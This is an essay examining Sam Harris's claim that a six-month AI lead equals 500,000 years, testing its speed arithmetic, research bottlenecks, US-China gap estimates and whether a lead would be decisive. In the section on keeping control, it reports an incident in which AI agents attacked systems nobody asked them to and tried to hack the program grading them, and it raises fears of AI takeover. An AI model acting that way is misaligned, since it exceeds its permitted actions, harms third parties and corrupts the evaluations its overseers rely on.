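# Sam Harris's claim that six months ahead in AI is 500,000 years ahead

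## What Harris said and where the line came from

Sam Harris is an American neuroscientist and philosopher who hosts the podcast *Making Sense* and wrote *The End of Faith*. In June 2016 he gave a talk at TEDSummit on the dangers of artificial intelligence, and TED released the recording that autumn. Nearly ten minutes in, he asked what the Russians or the Chinese would do if they heard that a Silicon Valley company was about to deploy a superintelligent AI. He said that such a machine could wage war with unprecedented power and that the contest would be winner-take-all. "To be six months ahead of the competition here," he said, "is to be 500,000 years ahead, at a minimum." It therefore seemed to him that "mere rumors of this kind of breakthrough could cause our species to go berserk." The quotations come from Harris (2016), *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us*, TED's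 written version of the talk.

Those sentences combine a claim about machine speed, a claim about what a short lead is worth, and a prediction about how people will behave when they hear of one. Any one of these could be false while another is true. A machine could think very fast without its owner winning anything, and a false rumour could start a panic over a lead that nobody has.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can learn and reason across many fields about as well as a person. Superintelligence usually means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Harris uses the word more loosely, and in the talk he also applies it to a machine that is no smarter than a team of university researchers but far faster. An intelligence explosion is the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that machines able to design better machines would improve themselves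 faster and faster.

### The argument of the talk

The race between countries takes up well under a minute of a talk that lasts more than fourteen. Harris's main subject was what he called a failure of intuition: people find it fun to think about AI destroying them, but nobody would enjoy hearing that their grandchildren will probably starve. He then offered the audience two doors. Behind one, progress in intelligent machines stops for good, which he thought would take something like a nuclear war or a global pandemic. Behind the other, people keep improving their machines until the machines are smarter than humans and begin to improve themselves, making Good's explosion possible. Harris did not expect the machines to turn malicious, but he thought a very competent machine whose goals differed slightly from ours might treat us the way we treat ants, which we don't hate but wipe out without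 a qualm when we want to put up a building.

In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris argued that anyone who doubted superintelligence was coming would have to reject one of three assumptions. The first is that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, which he considered nearly proven because brains are made of atoms and produce intelligence. The second is that we will keep improving our machines, because intelligence is either the source of everything we value or what we need to protect it. The third is that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. Harris placed a chicken, an ordinary person and the mathematician John von Neumann on a single scale and suggested that it extends far beyond von Neumann.

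Harris added that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will eventually lead to superintelligence if it continues. This makes his case for eventual superintelligence fairly robust, but the case has no bearing on the six-months line. It applies at any speed, so we can't use it to work out how far apart two competitors will be when they get close, or whether the one behind can still catch up, and so someone could accept all three assumptions and still think the 500,000-year figure is nonsense.

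The line draws on the next step of the talk, where Harris argued that speed alone would put a machine beyond our control. He supposed that an AI no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would think a million times faster than they do, and so would get through 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. He asked how anyone could understand a mind like that, let alone constrain it.

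Harris then described the best case, in which we design a safe machine on the first try, "an oracle that behaves exactly as intended." It could design machines that build other machines to do any physical work, for roughly the cost of raw materials. Human drudgery would end, and so would most intellectual work. Under the present economic and political order, Harris expected this to create a few trillionaires and leave everyone else "free to starve." He asked the question about the Russians and the Chinese directly after this, and said the six-months line a few sentences later.

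So the line belongs to the part of the talk in which the AI does exactly what its owners want, and the danger comes from the owners and from the states that fear them. This is easy to miss, partly because TED's written version separates the passage from the best-case paragraph above it with the heading "The next big arms race". In the recording, Harris goes straight from the starving to the Russians with an "And". He had already granted that the owners would control the AI, so a common objection to talk of winning an AI race doesn't apply to this sentence. The objection is that nobody would win because nobody would control the AI, which may well be true.

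Near the end, Harris returned to the race and dropped the comforting assumption. He said companies and governments will probably see themselves as racing against all others, and that "to win this race is to win the world", provided the winner doesn't destroy it a moment later. He therefore expected them to do whatever is easier first, and he thought building a superintelligence on its own was easier than building one that merges safely with human brains.

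### What the talk added to the 2015 essay

Most of the passage was already a year old. The website Edge used to ask scientists and writers one question a year, and its 2015 question was about machines that think. Harris (2015) answered with *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, which reads in places like a draft of the talk. In the full text, which the Daily Beast republished, Harris already asked what the Russians or the Chinese would do if they learned of a superintelligent AGI in Silicon Valley. He also used the phrase "winner-take-all" and thought that mere rumours might make our species "go berserk". The text includes the Stanford or MIT team running at a million times normal speed and doing 20,000 years of work in a week, but not the claim that six months ahead is 500,000 years ahead.

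The order in which Harris presents the race and the speed argument suggests how the line came about. In the essay, the race comes first. The speed argument follows a couple of paragraphs later, where Harris uses it to ask whether such a fast machine "would remain content to take direction from us". He never applies the figure to the Russians or the Chinese. In the talk, he moved the speed argument ahead of the race, so the audience had heard about the 20,000 years about two minutes before he got to the competition, and the new sentence applies the speed argument to the race.

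It also replaced a question. At the same point in the 2015 essay, Harris had asked how "our adversaries" would behave on the brink of a winner-take-all scenario. In the 2016 talk he gives the number instead, follows it with a "So", and uses it to explain why rumours would be dangerous. This changes the argument. Readers of the essay had to believe only that rivals would be frightened of a very powerful weapon. The talk adds an estimate of how far behind those rivals would be, which, unlike the question it replaced, could be wrong.

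In the essay, straight after mentioning the rumours, Harris wrote that chaos seemed a probable outcome even in the best case, where the AGI "remained perfectly obedient". There is little doubt, then, that he meant the race passage as a story about human beings.

### What Harris did not say

Harris did not predict a "preemptive war". Neither the phrase nor the idea of a first strike appears in the talk. He asked what Russia or China would do, left the question hanging, and said that people could go berserk, which might mean an attack but might equally mean a crash programme, sabotage or plain panic. Attack is a reasonable inference from a question about rival powers and a machine that can wage war. It is still the listener's inference. ("Preemptive" would also be a loose word for it, since it properly refers to a strike against an enemy who seems about to attack.)

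Harris also did not tell anyone to race, although the line could easily be used to argue for getting there first, with more money and fewer rules. He admitted that he had no solution, and he proposed something like a Manhattan Project on AI, after the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. He thought advanced AI would be built anyway, so the project's purpose would be "to understand how to avoid an arms race" and to build AI in line with human interests.

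### How the line spread

TED's page for the talk has recorded more than six million views. The written version, which appeared on 11 October 2016, included the six-months sentence unchanged but omitted the later remark about winning the world.

The attack reading appeared soon after the talk was recorded. On 7 October 2016 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a summary by Tucker Davey (2016), *Sam Harris TED Talk*. Davey quoted the six-months line and stated the link to processing speed that Harris had left implicit. He then added his own comment that governments and companies in an arms race might have strong incentives to build superintelligence first, or to "attack whoever is on the brink of creating it". A reader who knew the talk only from this summary could easily attribute the remark about attacking to Harris.

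Davey's summary is the only later quotation of the line that is easy to trace, and few if any serious works on the AI race seem to use it. The idea behind it is far more common. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports the argument that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world, citing Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The same paper quotes President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Harris put the idea compactly and memorably, but there is little sign that the many people who came to believe it got it from him.

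### What Harris has said since

Harris kept returning to the subject on his podcast. In a 2018 conversation, transcribed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*, MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AGI might gain power in a year or less. Harris asked him whether this assumed that the machine would improve itself, and how fringe the idea was among researchers. Both questions also applied to Harris's own claim from two years earlier. Yudkowsky replied that most researchers were too busy explaining why AGI was far off to have offered any argument that it would develop slowly once it arrived.

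By 2025 his position on racing had changed. In *Is AI aligned with our human interests?*, an interview that the media company Big Think released as a podcast that May, Harris (2025) said: "I think we need to win the arms race". His reason was China, because he did not want to find out what a totalitarian society would do with godlike power. He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which opting out would have been a mistake. He said he no longer thought autonomous weapons were bad almost by definition, and that he had shifted "to some degree" on how far to lean into a race that nobody could leave. He still called global cooperation the real solution. People who remember Harris as an advocate of winning the race are thinking of this interview, or something like it, rather than the talk.

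In *More From Sam*, an episode of *Making Sense* from the last days of 2025, Harris (2025) again imagined perfect success, an AI wholly obedient to its owners. This time he said what people had been reading into the talk for nine years, that the Chinese "would nuke us if they knew we had it". He meant this as an illustration of how combustible our species is. He then asked whether the United States would just bomb China if China had such a system and had proved it, and he put the chances at 50-50. This was a guess made in conversation, and he didn't explain how he reached it, but it does show that Davey's gloss was close to what Harris himself would come to think. In the same episode he said that we need to get out of the arms race, and that this would take an alliance of democracies strong enough to threaten China's economy, together with an offer to solve global problems jointly.

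He came closest to repeating the six-months line in April 2026, in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, a conversation with the technology critic Tristan Harris (no relation). If there really is a sudden step into superintelligence, Sam Harris said, then to be "2 months ahead of the competition is to basically win the world". The speed argument came up elsewhere in the episode, with a mind that works a million times faster than ours (the figure in the Big Think interview was a billion), but he no longer used it to say what a lead is worth, and he didn't repeat the 500,000-year figure.

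The newer version also rests on a different mechanism. In 2016 the leader was ahead because its machine thought so fast that it could do an enormous amount of work in half a year. In 2026 the leader wins because it has crossed a threshold that its rival hasn't reached, which would hold at almost any thinking speed. Harris also hedged the newer version. He said "if", said that we "could be" in some situation like that, and added the condition that the AI be sufficiently aligned with whoever builds it. Part of the time he seemed to be describing a logic that traps other people, but he plainly felt its pull himself, since he went on to say that "we just cannot lose to China". He ended by asking how anyone could become slow and careful under those conditions. Tristan Harris responded by asking how likely it is that we would control the AI that gave us such dominance.

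## How six months becomes 500,000 years

If a machine thinks a million times faster than a person, half a year of running time gives it 500,000 years of human thinking. Harris's other figure, 20,000 years, is the same calculation for one week, rounded up from about 19,200. Both figures are in thinking-years, the years a human mind would need to do the same thinking. The arithmetic is correct, but the million-fold speedup is doubtful, and so is the step from having done 500,000 years of thinking to being 500,000 years ahead.

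### Where the million comes from

Harris based the number on hardware speed. He said electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so "this machine should think about a ..." than its makers.

Harris gave no source, but the figure was already familiar in writing about AI risk. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, pointed out that the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second. A chip running at a billion cycles a second is a million times faster. He added that nerve signals travel at no more than one two-millionth of the speed of light, and that a synapse uses over a million times more energy per operation than thermodynamics requires. He concluded that it would be physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as ours without making it smaller or colder. Such a mind would do a year of thinking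 every 31 seconds. Yudkowsky also imagined an AI waiting a week for a laboratory to make some proteins, which he calculated would be 19,500 years of the machine's own time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a higher figure in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book Harris has called very interesting. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to one of its chapters, Bostrom thought digital minds could have components ten million times faster than neurons. That is the ratio between a processor running at two billion cycles a second and a neuron firing 200 times a second. In his worked example, a whole brain emulation (a working simulation of a human brain) runs a million times faster than a human brain and does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The blogger Milan quotes the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024).

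Yudkowsky was describing what physics allows, and Bostrom was working out what would follow if a mind ran that fast. Harris turns this into a forecast by saying "should". The comparison fits an emulation best, because an emulation goes through the same steps as the brain it copies. If each step takes a millionth of the time, the whole thought does too. An AI built some other way might need far more steps to reach the same thought.

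### From fast circuits to fast thought

Today's language models do need far more steps. A model writes in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and it generally has to finish one token before starting the next. Each token takes a lot of arithmetic. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses 49 billion of them on every token. It produces 78 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*.

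At a round 100 tokens a second, a model produces 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so the model is about 30 times as fast, and six months of running time equals 15 thinking-years.

Even this overstates the speed of the best models. *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, a comparison by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes 52 tokens a second and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 writes 79, both at their highest effort setting. These rates are about 16 and 24 times as fast as speech, which amounts to 8 and 12 years of thinking in six months.

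So where did the million go? At two billion cycles a second, a chip gets through about 27 million cycles for each word of the 100-token model's output. A neuron firing 200 times a second fires 80 times while its owner says a word. The model is therefore taking something like 330,000 times as many steps per word, which uses up nearly all of Bostrom's ten-million-fold advantage and leaves the factor of 30. (This is crude, since brains and chips both do an enormous number of things at once within each step.)

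Special hardware can recover some of it, so I wouldn't treat 30 as a ceiling. The Canadian startup Taalas builds a language model directly into a chip's circuitry, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* gives the company's figure of almost 17,000 tokens a second for each user. That is about 5,100 times as fast as speech, or 2,550 thinking-years in six months, which is still short of a million by a factor of about 200. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is also small. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, noted that it dates from July 2024 and that Taalas had compressed it aggressively.

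Speaking speed is a poor measure of thinking speed. People often grasp something faster than they could say it, which makes 30 too high. But nobody composes a research paper at 150 words a minute, so the model's advantage over a person writing one is far larger. Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 tokens per task on its main set of tests, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 for the same score. Claude Sonnet 5 writes 50% faster than GPT-6 Astra, but it is effectively slower because it uses 118,000 tokens per task, and it also scores lower.

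### Many copies instead of one fast mind

A company can also get 500,000 years of thinking by running many copies of a model. At 30 times human speed, each copy does 15 years of thinking in six months, so about 33,000 copies would be enough. A large data centre could run that many, but Harris meant 500,000 consecutive years, and here no copy does more than 15.

By a common estimate, the world has roughly nine million researchers. Together they do 500,000 person-years of work about every three weeks, but nobody thinks science advances 500,000 years in that time. Those 33,000 copies would do the work of a million extra researchers for half a year. That would be an enormous workforce for one company, but about a ninth the size of the existing research workforce.

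A mind with 500,000 consecutive years can use the results of year one in year two, whereas a million minds with six months each all start from the same place. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would. The guide acknowledges that a group brings together people who know different things. Copies of a single model have less of that advantage and are more likely to repeat each other's work.

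Economists represent this kind of duplication with an exponent, λ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research that increasingly automates itself, with progress depending on research effort raised to the power λ. When λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. If λ were one half, a value chosen only for illustration, the 33,000 copies would count as about 180, and six months of their work would be worth about 2,700 years instead of 500,000.

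### From thinking to progress

Even a single mind that really did run a million times faster would have to wait for things. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the relevant argument about computers in the 1960s. If a share f of a job can't go any faster, and the rest runs s times faster, then the whole job runs S times faster, where

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

S can never exceed 1/f, however large s becomes. In research, f is the share of time spent on work that faster thinking can't speed up, such as a drug trial that must follow patients for a year. The table gives the progress made in six months, measured in years of work at the ordinary human pace.

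| Share of research that can't go faster | Thinking 30 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 500,000 years |
| One part in a million | 15 years | 250,000 years |
| 1% | 12 years | 50 years |
| 10% | 4 years | 5 years |

A machine that thinks a million times faster than people would do a year's worth of research in about half a minute, so another half a minute of unavoidable waiting for each year's worth would halve Harris's figure. If a tenth of research has to go at its old pace, it hardly matters whether the machine thinks 30 times faster or a million times faster.

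The technology writer Kevin Kelly has made the same objection without the formula. *Superintelligence 6*, another of the reading group's guides, summarises him as arguing that slower processes would soon become the bottleneck, so faster thought couldn't speed up progress very much.

Yudkowsky answered this in the 2008 chapter. He asked readers to imagine a civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only with mechanical arms that move a few microns a second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into building faster arms. Physics doesn't require the arms to be slow, since molecules interact in trillionths of a second or less, and the engineer Eric Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators that would perform over a million operations a second. In Amdahl's terms, a clever enough thinker would find ways to shrink f. This is a good reply, because the formula treats f as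 fixed, and a mind with centuries to plan each experiment would surely need fewer of them. But the table shows how far f would have to shrink. In Yudkowsky's own story the machine spends its first week waiting for laboratories and couriers, and he admitted that he had imagined the whole scenario.

Thinking faster would not speed up experiments even in AI research, which ought to be a favourable case for Harris because its experiments happen inside computers. Those computers already run at electronic speed, so a training run that takes two months on a given set of chips will take two months however quickly the mind that ordered it can think.

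How much this matters depends on whether a lab can make up for a shortage of chips with better thinking. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A high σ means one input can easily replace the other, while a σ of zero means the two are needed in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, so more of one is useless without more of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers a first estimate from data, but two versions of its model give opposite answers. In the baseline version, computing power and research labour are strong substitutes, so AI research could speed up without many more chips. The other version accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and its estimate of σ is about zero. If that is right, Harris's machine would spend most of its 500,000 years waiting for hardware. The paper warns that its data on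 computing and wages are limited, so neither estimate deserves much confidence. The main question is whether small experiments can show what will work in the largest models.

Chips are only one possible shortage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds data, and human labour for any part of research that AI can't yet do. It also separates the computing power used for experiments from the power used to train and run models. The distinction matters here because a chip running one of the 33,000 copies can't run an experiment at the same time.

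*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is closer to Yudkowsky's side on one point, because it lets the share of tasks that only humans can do shrink as the technology improves. A 1% improvement cuts that share by μ per cent. If μ were 1, the technology would have to become ten times better to cut the share from 10% to 1%. But the model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so it can't show whether they would stop the process.

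People who expect an intelligence explosion often talk about decades of progress in a few years or months. By Amdahl's law, a thinker a million times faster than humans would make fifty years of progress in six months if f is 1%. That would be an unprecedented upheaval, but it is 10,000 times less progress than Harris claims.

### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, challenged the speed argument on different grounds. In their podcast conversation, *Surviving the Cosmos*, Harris (2016) compared AIs to teenagers who think a million times faster than their parents. A week of scheming, he said, would give them the equivalent of 20,000 years of their parents' time.

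Deutsch replied that a difference in speed "has to be judged relative to the available hardware". He argued that before the machines have done 20,000 years of thinking, they will have done 10,000, and before that 5,000. "There will be a moment when they have done one year," he said, and at that point they would want to take us along with them. People could then adopt the machines' ideas if those were better than ours, or argue the machines out of them if they were worse.

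This doesn't help much on its own. A mind running a million times faster than ours reaches the one-year mark 31 seconds after someone switches it on, and Harris objected that he was talking about minutes or hours. Deutsch answered that technology able to do this over years would come before technology able to do it over minutes, and that the earlier technology would take the form of brain add-ons, which people could use too. His argument therefore depends on machine speeds rising gradually and human speeds rising with them.

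Harris asked what would happen if superhuman AI were easier to build than the implants. He said we might even need a superintelligent AI to tell us how to connect ourselves to one, and by then it could be "an angry little god in a box" with its own goals. Deutsch found this "a bit implausible", but he later agreed that no deep principle rules out the nightmare.

So far, Harris and Deutsch have each been half right. Speeds have risen gradually, and GPT-6 Astra, which thinks at 16 times the pace of speech, still needs about three weeks to do a year of thinking. But no implant lets a person keep up with it, and Harris was right to doubt that one would arrive in time. Deutsch's point about hardware is a stronger objection to the six-months claim, because a competitor who falls behind can buy the same chips and doesn't need an implant.

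### What "at a minimum" could mean

Harris may just have meant by "at a minimum" that a million was a cautious figure for the speed. Bostrom's figure of ten million would have given five million years.

He more likely meant that he was counting speed alone, without the higher intelligence he also expected machines to reach. Bostrom distinguished the two, using "quality superintelligence" for a mind that can do intellectual work people can't manage in practice, however long they take. Yudkowsky's chapter quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who doubted that even a greatly sped-up dog's mind would reach a single human insight in a thousand years. If machines ever surpass our intelligence as far as we surpass dogs', any number of human years will understate the gap.

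Harris's figure could well be too low for that kind of machine. But he gave it as a minimum, so it also has to hold for the machine he described, whose only advantage is speed. If a tenth of that machine's research must go at the ordinary pace, it gains five years of progress in six months.

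## Whether a six-month lead would decide the contest

Five years of progress in six months is a tiny fraction of what Harris claimed, but it might still be enough to win. A lead that large is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term, which he defined in *Superintelligence* as an advantage that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". This is a very high bar, which the United States has never come near despite having the world's strongest armed forces for decades.

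Bostrom argued that the importance of a lead depends on how it compares with the length of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will finish before a rival a few months behind has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and a few months between them will hardly matter. He thought either outcome was possible if the takeoff lasted months or a few years.

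Suppose that each side's capability doubles every T, and that the leader is ahead by a time L. The leader is then more capable than the rival by a factor of

2^(L/T)

A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, 64 times if it doubles every month, and about 67 million times if it doubles every week. To be ten times as capable, the leader needs a doubling time of less than about 55 days. Harris's ratio of a million would take 20 doublings in six months, or one every nine days.

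Capability has no natural unit, so it isn't obvious what "64 times as capable" would mean for a laboratory or an air force, and nobody knows how large the ratio must be for one side to dominate the other. The formula also assumes steady growth without end. If capability reaches a ceiling, the rival catches up six months after the leader gets there, so to win, the leader would have to do something irreversible in that time. If growth keeps accelerating, as I. J. Good expected, the same six-month lead produces a rising ratio, and a lead that was harmless for years can become overwhelming.

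### How large the leads are

Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The data end in December 2025. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, put the American lead at six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

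A newer estimate from Epoch AI compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and the best of which are mostly Chinese. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150) but below Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

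Epoch warns that both versions probably understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers work harder at the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

Leading American laboratories are much closer to each other. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in mid-April 2026, scored about the same on Epoch's index as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from early March. In Artificial Analysis's more recent tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 got the same score. Harris imagined the Russians or the Chinese hearing about a company in Silicon Valley, but the company's closest competitor would probably be another American laboratory a few miles away.

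Some reports put the gap with China near zero. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the performance gap had "effectively closed" and that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October. These figures don't necessarily conflict with Epoch's, because a small percentage gap can represent months of progress. Open models trailed by eight points on Epoch's index, only about 5% of the top score, but OpenAI took more than eight months to gain as many points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

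The evidence on the size of the lead has also changed since the spring. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) tallied Moonshot's own published results on 35 tests and found that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a worry that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

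All of these measurements estimate L, and none estimates T. American models have been months ahead of Chinese ones since 2023 without the United States dominating anybody, so a six-month lead doesn't always win. But this is very weak evidence about what a six-month lead would do in the middle of a takeoff.

### Whether the leader speeds up first

A winner-take-all contest needs four things to be true. The leader must enter very fast growth before the rival does, the rival must be unable to catch up by copying or stealing, superior thinking must produce superior force, and the leader must keep control of the system.

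The obvious objection on growth is that nobody outside the laboratories can see it happening at anything near the necessary speed. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch's insights team, discussed the evidence in Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). The most striking figure he had seen was that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, was doubling every month. He thought this suggested that they find it valuable, but he didn't consider it strong evidence of an intelligence explosion within six months. Spending is an input, and some of it may have moved over from ChatGPT.

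Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees more acceleration than Denain does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He has information about Anthropic's models that Denain lacks. Both could still be right, because progress can speed up a great deal without T falling to a month, especially if research has to wait for experiments.

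The leader also needs to grow at least as fast as the rival. If the leader's capability doubles every two months and the rival's doubles every month, a rival that starts six months late draws level a year after the leader began. This is why Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the real American advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, not a few months of research. He expects that computing power to produce more and more research as AIs take over the work of researchers. If he is right, the United States is more likely to have a decisive lead than the measured gap suggests, and China could not get one just by being first.

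### Whether the rival can copy its way level

AI developers that are behind have been good at catching up, partly through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In May, Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), had described how laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest a model's answers.

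Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. Chhabra thinks the American lead would be around 18 months without it, which would mean distillation has cut the lead by nine to twelve months. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Anthropic sells the models being distilled and wants tougher rules, so its estimate needs independent support. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models.

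Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that the United States could keep superintelligence to itself. He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely, as other countries did with the atomic bomb, "unless the DSA [decisive strategic advantage] is decisive immediately". Sam Roggeveen quotes him in *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, published by the Lowy Institute.

But a company on the verge of superintelligence could stop selling access to its models. Outsiders can't distil a model that is used only inside its maker's laboratory, so a rival that had relied on copying would fall back just when the lead began to matter. The measured gap could therefore understate the gap in a takeoff. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) similarly separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data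 from what it gets from the United States, and ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down.

Spies could still steal the model, but they would need chips to run it. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, ten times the computing power gives a lead of one to two years. The measured gap is shorter than that, so China is presumably making up the difference through distillation, smuggled chips or good engineering.

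### Whether better thinking becomes superior force

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, points out in *The Race to What?* (2026) that a model's good test results aren't enough to give a country drones. Its other needs include minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and a way of moving equipment to the war. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a historical argument in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, and all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics.

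Nuclear weapons are an even bigger obstacle. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines and mobile launchers can destroy its enemy's cities without any AI. To dominate such a country, the country ahead in AI would have to disable or intercept nearly everything its rival could fire, and be confident beforehand that it could.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the best reply in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to solve robotics, allowing robot factories to build more robot factories and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks a decisive military advantage would not require "godlike advances". His reply addresses the objections about factories and missiles, but the buildup he describes would take time. He finds it plausible that growth could reach tens of per cent a year and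 that the leaders' economies would be far larger than the others within a decade at most. At 30% a year, a six-month head start makes an economy 14% larger.

Hacking would be quicker. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model can find software weaknesses and chain them together on its own, and that a government with a new capability like this could field it "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that Anthropic took the timescale from weapons development in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones. He also isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. With Mythos Preview, Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, although a rival without the model couldn't do the same. Hackers with a six-month lead could do enormous damage, but to dominate the world they would have to reach every nuclear force at once, and the evidence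 that they could is weaker than the evidence for any other premise in the argument.

### Whether the leader keeps control

Harris granted this premise in the talk, but people who use his argument today can't just assume it. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The harm was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months, about the length of the lead that is supposed to bring victory, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

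Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei warning that AI may escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. The reply in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back, rather than on chance. That is reasonable, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows.

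The four premises are also in tension. A faster takeoff makes a six-month lead more likely to be decisive, because the rival has less time to start or to copy the leader. But the leader also has less time to check what it has built, so it is more likely to lose control.

### The lead as a policy

Anthropic's *2028* describes two scenarios for the year in which the company expects AI to transform the world. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and stopped most distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States has failed to act and Chinese models are "only a few months behind".

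The bad future looks a lot like the present. Harris thought a six-month lead would be worth 500,000 years, but Anthropic calls a lead of about that size neck-and-neck, and worries that such a narrow gap would push companies to release models without proper precautions. It wants a longer lead so that democracies have time to set the rules, deter aggression and bargain with Beijing over safety. None of this requires a decisive advantage, and Anthropic says the race has no finish line. But it also expects the lead to compound, as more chips produce better algorithms and better AI produces better weapons, and a lead that kept compounding could become decisive.

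Amodei goes further in his own essay. He thinks a Chinese lead would let projects tied to the Communist Party "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. That is nearly a decisive advantage, but he doesn't say how long the lead would have to be. He has a more modest use in mind for an American lead, which would let democracies slow down to make AI safer, but only by as much as they are ahead. He also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

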